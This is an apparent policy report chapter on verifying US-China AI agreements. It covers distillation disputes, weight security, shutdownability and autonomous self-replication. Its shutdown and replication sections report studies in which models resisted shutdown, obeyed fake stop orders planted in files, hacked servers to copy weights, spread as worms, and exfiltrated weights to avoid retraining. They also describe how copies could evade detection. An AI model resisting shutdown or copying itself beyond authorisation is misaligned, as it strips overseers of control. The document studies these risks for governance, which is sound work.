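In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026). In June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the complaints an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*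 (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

Governments then joined the dispute. In July, after Washington threatened sanctions over the alleged copying, Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese data (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). On 8 September, American agencies including the National Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere used, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top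 Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Much of the evidence, however, comes from competitors of the accused firms, and EconoTimes points out that this evidence doesn't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

The dispute matters for weight security because even strong protection of the weights doesn't prevent this sort of copying. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on queries per login, but 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each. If a developer then publishes the copy's weights, terrorists can download a model with some of the original's abilities but without its safeguards. China could fully meet a shared standard for weight security while its companies kept copying American models this way, and American officials would probably feel cheated.

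### Fences around Russian uranium

The United States has paid to improve a rival's security before. As the Soviet Union collapsed in late 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades, the Nunn-Lugar programme and related efforts paid for fences, alarms, radiation detectors, secure containers and storage buildings. These measures were meant to prevent thefts like one in 1992, when an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, smuggled out about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, taking so little at a time that the plant wrote it off as normal losses.

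Russia could accept the help because it was desperately short of money and because installing fences revealed little about warhead design. Russian guards stayed in charge. The Americans got the right to check how Russia used the aid, but for years they could not enter some of the most sensitive buildings, and at some sites they accepted substitutes such as photographs.

It was even easier for the United States, which had more weapons material than it needed and no wish to steal Russia's. Better Russian security therefore deprived American spies of very little. This is the biggest difference from AI, where a rival would like to have the model weights being protected.

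Uranium is also easier to keep track of. A plant can detect a theft by weighing its stock carefully, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The most useful security equipment is also harder to give to a rival. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, but it depends on the kind of advanced chips that Washington tries to keep from China, so an American programme to secure Chinese data centres would soon conflict with American export controls.

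China doesn't need the money anyway. The United States could more easily share know-how, such as how to screen staff, limit access and run drills. RAND has already published much of it. Russia let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear material after it annexed Crimea. But the fences and alarms were already in place by then, which is an argument for choosing help that keeps working after the two sides stop cooperating.

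### Inspectors who might be thieves

A state that wants to confirm its rival's security has to send someone to look, and that person may be a spy. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access approved by the organisation that holds them. An inspector could also plant a device, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The conflict between securing weights and giving a rival's officials access gets worse as security improves. At SL4, a company should keep third parties away from the weights and ban unauthorised devices. At SL5, it should supervise everyone who enters. A developer could hardly meet those levels and also give Chinese or American officials unrestricted access to the building.

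Drills with a decoy might avoid some of this. The developer would store a worthless file, as large as the real weights and behind the same defences, and a team acceptable to both governments would try to steal it using only methods available to criminals. The rival would learn if the team failed, but would hear about a success only after the developer had fixed the vulnerability. Inspectors would still need some assurance that the developer wasn't guarding the decoy better than the real weights. A pass would also be little evidence of defence against states, but the shared standard wouldn't promise that.

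A government's actions outside inspections may be better evidence of whether it values its rival's security. Suppose American intelligence finds a criminal gang inside Moonshot's network. Warning Beijing would protect everyone from the gang, but it would also reveal that the Americans had been watching, and they might lose their own access. A government that gives such a warning gives up an intelligence advantage to make its rival more secure. So does one that reports a flaw in software that both countries' data centres use, when its own spies could have exploited it. Prosecuting people who sell a rival's stolen weights would require less sacrifice and so be less convincing, though a government that let its own companies buy them would show that it did not value its rival's security. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry warnings about gangs if both governments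 agreed.

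## Shutdown: the model's behaviour and the operator's power to switch it off

Once an AI agent has exceeded its limits, someone has to stop it. Researchers use "shutdownable" in two senses, and states would have to specify in any agreement which one they meant. Model-level shutdownability means that the model does not resist or evade being stopped. Infrastructure-level shutdownability means that the operator can stop every running copy whatever the model does. A system can have either property without the other. A model that does not resist shutdown may be running in so many places that nobody can locate every copy. A model that does resist may be confined to one building where the operator can cut the power.

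### Why a system with a goal may resist

A machine can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because almost any task goes better if the machine doing it stays on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some systems are too limited for this to matter. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that doesn't represent the possibility of people turning it off and has no way to prevent them.

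Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that does understand its off switch would leave the switch working. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it waits and she always judges correctly, she will allow the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 (0.6 × 10). The robot therefore does better by leaving its switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

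People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. When the stakes are symmetrical like this, the robot defers only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks its own plan is to be bad. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5% of the time. Refusing to defer is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

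The reassuring result therefore holds only if the system is uncertain about what people want and people are fairly good at judging its plans. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary when the human is not fully rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot with another way to learn what it needs may prefer to disable the switch first and decide afterwards. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the AI know different things, giving either of them more information can make the AI wait less. A rival government relying on this reasoning would have to establish how unsure a foreign model was about human wishes and how highly it rated human judgment, and nobody knows how to inspect for either.

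### Thornley's theorems

Thornley sets designers three goals. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, it should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should otherwise pursue its aims competently. Thornley then proves three theorems about agents that meet some innocent-sounding conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. Roughly, they are:

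1. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to keep people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed.
2. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up something now to influence the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

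The second theorem, the least obvious, can be illustrated with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might find zero to five facts before either an early shutdown or a late one, which gives 36 pairs of one early and one late ending. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer when shutdown comes at the same time, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other pairs, at least 30, it prefers one ending to the other, although nobody gave it a preference about shutdown.

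Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would like to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told. An urgent order to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about avoiding harm has a reason to obey. Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but doubted that developers could become confident that the dislike was strong and general enough.

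Thorstad may well be right about how most models will behave. But rivals would need to be sure about particular models, and Thornley's doubt is more relevant to that.

Researchers have also tried to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. In small simulated worlds, such agents learned to collect coins efficiently within whatever time they had. Thorstad points out that they also passed up chances to run longer and collect more, so the design reduces performance, which a developer in a close race would be reluctant to accept.

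### Experiments on today's models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, began the best-known experiments in 2025. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, counts more than 100,000 trials and puts the highest rate at 97%.

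Instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's was still 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. Surprisingly, most models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's message.

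A team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That explanation would hardly reassure a model trying to survive, so the original results probably reflect confusion and eagerness to finish the task more than self-preservation. Thorstad adds that none of the runs involved serious harm, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model. In a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios that Perez cites, resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misaligned behaviour, at about 16%.

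This year's largest test avoids some of these problems. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took records of agents at work, inserted an order to stop, and asked seven models to respond. They used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the order and ten points in each record, which makes 63,000 tests. The models could also check a digital signature to find out whether the order came from their real operator. With that check available, they failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Earlier runs had offered no such check, and in another experiment the researchers hid fake stop orders in files that the agents read. The results for command-line tasks were:

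| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

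Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown orders it couldn't verify, but none of those it could. This caution seems sensible compared with Gemini's behaviour, because almost anyone who could insert a sentence into a file could shut Gemini down. An agreement that penalised every ignored order would therefore favour models that unauthorised people can shut down.

In the tests built from real developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine, which makes them harder to excuse. Kimi K3, for instance, verified one order and then put off stopping because it had finished its work but not yet submitted it. The models were responding to replayed records, so most of these tests measure a first reaction rather than a determined effort to avoid shutdown. The results also may not predict how a future model with more at stake would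 behave, since it may act differently when it suspects a test.

### From an order to a stopped system

As Perez points out, the harness that carries out a model's commands is ordinary software, so an operator can cut it off whatever the model writes. For a company with many data centres, a complete shutdown takes six steps:

1. Find every copy. The operator needs a current register of where the model is running, including work that agents have scheduled or handed to other agents.
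2. Get authority. Someone on duty must be entitled to give the order and willing to give it.
3. Revoke access. The operator cancels the agents' passwords and keys, so that anything still running can do less.
4. Stop the jobs, in the right order. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a new task if an agent stops sending it a regular signal. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.
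5. Cut the power if the software route fails. This includes batteries and generators.
6. Confirm that nothing restarts. Lu would have an independent verifier look for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works.

If the register is incomplete, the operator may have to stop a lot of unrelated work to be safe. A shutdown also cannot undo what an agent has already done to someone else's computers.

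In June, the United States restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which came close to a real test of the second and third steps. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. But closing a service to customers is easier than stopping every copy, because it needn't affect the copies a company runs for itself.

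Governments may be overconfident about the fifth step. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to find the right building, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

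Even small failure rates add up across many sites. Suppose a model runs at 50 sites, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing to stop. The chance that at least one keeps running is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

One site that stays on may be enough to continue whatever alarmed the operator. To reduce the chance that at least one of the 50 sites stays on to 5%, each site's failure rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The easiest way to do this is to cut the power as a backup. If the software shutdown fails 1% of the time and the power cut independently fails 10% of the time, a site stays on only 0.1% of the time. If all the sites use the same faulty software, however, their failures aren't independent. The chance that any site ignores the order could then be as low as 1%, but if one did, all 50 would.

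### When essential services depend on the model

Even an operator with a perfect off switch may be afraid to use it. If a province's ambulance dispatchers rely on the model, stopping it could lead to deaths that evening, while the danger from a misbehaving agent may still be uncertain. Officials would be tempted to wait for better evidence. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one.

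*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper published in August, lists this dependence among 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It would be difficult to reverse, because restraint would do more immediate harm as the economy and the armed forces come to rely on AI. Barnett considers five of the other developments almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model.

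A dangerous model would also be hard to get rid of. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and a developer could delete them all and still have no way to prove it to a rival. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, though this would stop useful work as well as dangerous work.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This is a good reason to keep registers of chips and practise shutdowns, which are fairly cheap, but a weaker one for expensive restrictions, since the same argument would apply at any date. Governments could also test for dependence by requiring essential services to show that they can run for a day without any particular model, much as hospitals already practise for power cuts.

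### What a rival could witness

The operator's power to switch a model off is much easier for a rival to confirm than the model's behaviour. Chinese observers could choose a declared American data centre, see the shutdown order go out, and time how long power use and network traffic took to fall. They could then stay for a day to see whether anything restarted. None of this would require access to the weights. The observers would need to know that the computing jobs were real, and the operator could help show this with the sealed computing records already proposed for data centres.

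A shutdown drill may test only whether an operator can switch off a model that isn't trying to avoid being stopped. A model might comply in every drill and resist only when the shutdown was real. It could also mislead the staff so that nobody gave the order, since the evidence of trouble may come from the system itself. A drill at declared sites would also miss copies running elsewhere.

Part of this can be answered. No model can run on a chip without power, so the later steps don't depend on the model's behaviour. The organisers could also run the drill in a closed environment on a test agent instructed to keep working for as long as it can. If the operator stopped it as quickly as an idle program, the drill would test more than wiring and paperwork, and would give some evidence that the operator can stop a model that tries to keep running. It would still be weak evidence about a model much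 more capable than the test agent.

Ordinary failures to stop AI systems are common enough to make drills useful. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where the system was an agent or caused physical harm, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it. OpenAI took two and a half hours to halt an agent that had reached the internet, the sort of delay that practice could shorten.

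Armed forces have a different objection, that an enemy could target a known off switch. An enemy who had watched dozens of drills would know which buildings mattered and how long a shutdown took, and might try to trigger one at the start of a war. The fake orders that stopped Gemini suggest how an attack on the software route could work. Operators could reduce the danger, but not remove it, by requiring signed orders, keeping the final switch inside the building, and showing observers only the clock and the meters.

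Both governments would probably insist on exempting military sites. The exemption would do less damage here than in most agreements, because a state has good reason to want an off switch for its own weapons. However, its rival would have to accept that the state has one without seeing the evidence.

### Who may give the order

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want kill switches but have not settled who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments from places including the United States, Europe and China, and found binding duties to stop AI systems in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

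The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). According to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), Britain rejected calls for a kill switch in September but now wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

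Giving more people the power to switch off a model does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. If too many people have the power, some may misuse it for pranks or sabotage.

Neither state would let its rival control the off switch for its AI systems, just as neither would install the other's enforcement hardware. But a government that sees a foreign AI agent attacking its hospitals should be able to ask the operator to shut it down and get a quick answer. The operator's duty officer, who can act within minutes, should probably decide first, with the operator's own government able to overrule a refusal.

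### A sample shutdown clause

1. *The operator of a covered model keeps a register of every running copy. On an order from its duty officer or its government, it stops every copy within 60 minutes and keeps them stopped until the person who gave the order agrees to a restart.*
2. *Each year, each state holds 300 software shutdown drills and 30 power-cut drills at its declared civilian facilities. The other state chooses the facilities and the times, gives two hours' notice, and measures the result.*
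3. *In at least 30 of the software drills, the operator must stop a test agent that has instructions to keep working.*
4. *Either state may ask the other to stop a model that is causing serious harm. The other state stops it or explains its refusal within 60 minutes.*
5. *Essential services that use a covered model show once a year that they can operate for 24 hours without it.*

The numbers in the second paragraph follow from the example of 50 sites. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 300 clean software drills would suggest a failure rate of no more than about 1%, and 30 clean power cuts would suggest a rate of no more than about 10%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance that any of the 50 sites would keep running is at most about 5%. With software drills alone, the same conclusion would require about 3,000 clean drills. The confidence is a little below 95% because both estimates have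 to be right, and it would fall much further if one inattentive duty officer could cause both failures.

Three hundred drills a year across 50 sites would cause limited disruption. Each site would stop one model for a while six times a year, and the other sites could serve the affected customers in the meantime. Power cuts are more disruptive because they interrupt everything in the building.

A trial at a few sites in each country would do much to settle whether to rely on the infrastructure version. The case for it would be strong if operators stopped the test agents about as fast as idle programs, and if outsiders never found a covered model still running after its operator had reported a complete stop. One such discovery during a real incident should count for more than hundreds of successful drills. The model-level version should be included in the agreement if researchers could tell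 from a model's weights whether it would resist shutdown, and could show a rival the result without revealing the weights. Until then, developers can test their own models for resistance, using stop orders the models can verify.

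## Copying without permission

A model that copied itself to unregistered sites could survive a shutdown that worked at every registered one. Negotiators might therefore want a rule against autonomous replication, in which a model sets up running copies of itself that no authorised person approved. Few governments would object, but they would have to decide whether to forbid only the copying or also any model capable of it.

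### Ability, act and opportunity

A model has the ability to replicate if it could set up a working copy of itself when given the chance. It has the opportunity if it can reach both its weights and a computer powerful enough to run them. A skilled model may have no opportunity because its machine has no network, and a careless company may give plenty of opportunity to a model that lacks the skill to use it.

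Testers can measure a model's ability to copy itself by telling it to do so. If it succeeds, the copy will be running somewhere, though possibly on a machine nobody is monitoring. The model's opportunity to copy itself depends mostly on passwords, file permissions and network connections, which an inspector can examine directly. A model may have both the ability and the opportunity but never use them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) calls the inclination to replicate "propensity" and treats it separately from capability.

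### Most copying is ordinary

When more people use a chatbot in the evening, the operator's software starts more copies of the model, then closes them at night. Agents also launch sub-agents that often run on the same model. A busy service may start copies thousands of times a day, so requiring a person to approve each one would shut the service down.

Some operators may let an AI agent manage the copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test in which agents had to keep a busy service running and were not told to copy themselves. Some started far too many copies, while others stayed within their limits. Larger models in the same family were generally riskier, but some highly capable models behaved perfectly. In some cases, a threat of shutdown led models to copy themselves even though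 they had been told not to.

An agent that starts too many copies in its operator's own cluster is doing its job badly, but the operator can still stop them. The rule should therefore depend on who authorised the copies and where they run. For example, a manager could approve up to 500 copies of a model in two named data centres until Friday. A 501st copy would be a breach, as would any copy outside those data centres. Engineers from hostile governments could use the same records to determine whether either breach had occurred.

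The word "itself" causes more trouble because an agent can install a different model on a rented server, as in the earlier example about confinement, and that model may be just as hard to stop. A precise rule would cover any AI model that an agent starts.

### How far the tests have got

To spread outside its operator's control, a model would have to complete four steps:

1. Obtain a set of weights, its own or another model's.
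2. Obtain computing power, by paying for it or breaking into someone's machine.
3. Install the weights and the software around them, and get the copy running.
4. Survive attempts to remove it.

The first tests to attract wide attention covered little more than the third step. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 9 of 10. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program that was running its model.

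The researchers had put the weights and agent software in the working folder and supplied the tools and chips, so neither model had to steal weights or find a computer. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), presents its test as the first to cover the whole task. Air and colleagues point out that the agent again had direct access to the target machine. The Fudan results showed that models could install themselves, but escaping would require much more.

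AISI instead tested the skills separately, in a set of tasks called RepliBench. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of 20 families of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds on 7% of tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate.

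In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps. Their agents had to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | Released | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
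| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and the copies spread to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

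The servers were easy targets, each with one simple weakness and no real defences, and the agents knew where to look. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle in the real world. But the models they tested are already old. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 break-ins out of 12 on AISI's hardest range suggest that the strongest closed models no longer need such easy targets.

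### Worms and television boxes

Two later experiments tested how far copies could spread. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that needs only one graphics chip. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 vulnerable machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines (62%) within a week. Conventional worms use a fixed set of attacks, but this one devised an attack for each machine. It installed its model on captured machines with suitable chips, and copies on weaker machines used the model remotely, so removing any one machine would not have stopped it.

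In October, Anthropic's researchers tried much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters, or weights, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also tested copying across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other trial, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, which adds that GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

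The software developer Gregory Kurtzer objected that this involved no self-replication and no hacking, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). His objection has some merit, since the devices required no login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough to copy onto such devices to match GLM-5.2 by the end of this year if they keep improving at their past rate. That extrapolation is rough, and it does not cover how such models would fare against devices with passwords.

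Copies on household devices would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes, and it produced only about one word every three or four seconds. 华尔街见闻 reports their estimate that a network of two million such devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. A data centre with 100,000 of those chips has 2,500 times as much.

### Surviving removal

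Removal is the hardest step to test, because it depends on how quickly defenders react. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Suppose a copy attacks one new server an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, as the copies did in the third round of one of Palisade's chained tests. It needs about 17 hours to produce one successor. If defenders remove every copy after 10 hours, each leaves 0.6 successors on average and the population dies out. If they take 10 days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies need to detect an intrusion, each copy leaves about 14 (0.06 × 240). This calculation exaggerates the growth, because it assumes an endless supply of vulnerable servers.

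Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that large models could spread unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network looks suspicious. This is less reassuring about small models, since a compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly as much as a film. Defenders can still isolate infected machines, cancel stolen passwords and patch weaknesses, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. But Anthropic advised preparing for a world in which self-copying models are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

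### Would a model do it unasked?

In all these tests, people told the model to spread or built it to do so. There is much less evidence that a model would start on its own. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

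In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. They covered only systems available by mid-2025, so the rating is weak evidence about today's models.

In a newer and more worrying result, three Claude agents attacked each other with self-replicating malware after Anthropic gave them conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Such malware need not contain an AI model, so a ban on copying models might not cover it. But the case suggests that agents may use self-spreading code when it helps them finish a job, even without any wish to survive.

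### The purest common interest, with two exceptions

It is hard to see what a government would gain from AI copies that nobody controls, though it might benefit from a rival's poorly guarded weights or from hacking models of its own. It could not use uncontrolled copies for spying or war because nobody could give them orders, and they might attack hospitals at home as readily as abroad. Following the rule also takes little extra work, since companies already track their running copies to manage their chips. As with confinement, the main reason to check would be to catch carelessness.

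Cyber weapons are the main exception. A state might want an agent that spreads through a rival's military network, particularly one with no outside connection, where the agent would have to work without instructions from its operators. The United States is interested in AI for cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for such work. That work may not involve agents that copy themselves, but an agency that wanted this ability would be reluctant to give it up.

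The self-copying that makes such a weapon useful also makes it hard to recall. Guan and colleagues put the damage from NotPetya, a conventional worm released in 2017, at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for it, yet it hit Russian companies too. An AI worm could be worse, because an agent able to rewrite its own software might remove an expiry date its makers built in.

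Open-weight models are the other exception. Anyone may copy one, and that isn't autonomous replication, because a person decided to do it. But if a criminal in a third country tells a Chinese open-weight model to spread itself, Beijing has no operator to punish, and the developer, such as Z.ai or Alibaba, can't shut it down. An agreement could require each state to prosecute people who release such worms from its territory, but states couldn't guarantee that no published model would ever spread this way.

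### Banning the ability or banning the act

A clause against the ability might read:

*No developer may train or release a model that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help.*

Public models have probably made this clause obsolete already. Qwen3.6-27B met its terms in a third of Palisade's runs, and it needs only one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Negotiators could set a higher bar, such as replication across well-defended networks, but closed models may be close to meeting that too. The ability also consists largely of installing software on unfamiliar machines and fixing what goes wrong, work that customers pay for.

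Companies have moved away from treating autonomous replication as a trigger for safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds for its ASL-3 safeguards in 2026, and OpenAI made it a research topic that no longer holds up releases.

A clause against the act might read:

*No AI system may start a running copy of itself or of any other AI model unless a named person has approved the number of copies, the machines they may run on and the date by which they must stop.*

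This clause is precise enough to apply, and it doesn't restrict ordinary services. It also bans self-spreading weapons whose commanders don't know where they will go next, so both governments would probably demand an exemption for their intelligence services. Its main weakness is that a rival learns of a violation only after the copy exists, when it may be too late to find every copy made from it.

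The agreement could also limit agents' opportunities to copy models without permission. It could forbid operators from giving agents access to the weights of powerful models, or passwords that let them start jobs on unapproved machines. Inspectors could test these limits before anything went wrong. For example, a human engineer using only the agent's passwords and tools could try to get a dummy file of weights out of the building. Because a human would carry out the test, the result would not depend on whether a model recognised it.

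### What logs and reports could confirm

Inside a declared data centre, a rival could do much to confirm that no unapproved copies are running. Every running copy occupies particular chips, so the operator can list when and where each one started, and inspectors can compare the list with the approvals. If the approvals cover 4,000 copies and the chips are running 4,060, the operator must explain the extra 60. Unlike the logs of agents' actions, this list need not contain customers' private business, so a computer that both sides trusted could check all of it instead of a sample. The sealed computing records would help to show that the operator hadn't left anything out.

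Facility logs don't cover a copy on a hacked server elsewhere. They may record a suspicious transfer out of the building, but not what happened next. There may also be no transfer to record. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine.

An incident report can show that a model escaped, but it is more useful if it also helps the other government find the copies. Developers could give both governments a cryptographic fingerprint of each model's weights. If Chinese investigators found an unknown model on a hospital's server, they could compare its fingerprint with those on file and ask the matching model's developer for help. A match would be strong evidence that the model was a copy, but a mismatch would prove little because compressing or retraining a model changes its fingerprint.

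A lack of incident reports would prove even less, since Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect or attribute. But each government could, without its rival's permission, run decoy servers that look vulnerable and have the chips a copied model would need. If the decoys repeatedly caught copies of a rival company's unpublished model that no incident report had mentioned, that company's clean logs would then be weak evidence.

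## Self-improvement: which AI-driven research counts as unsanctioned

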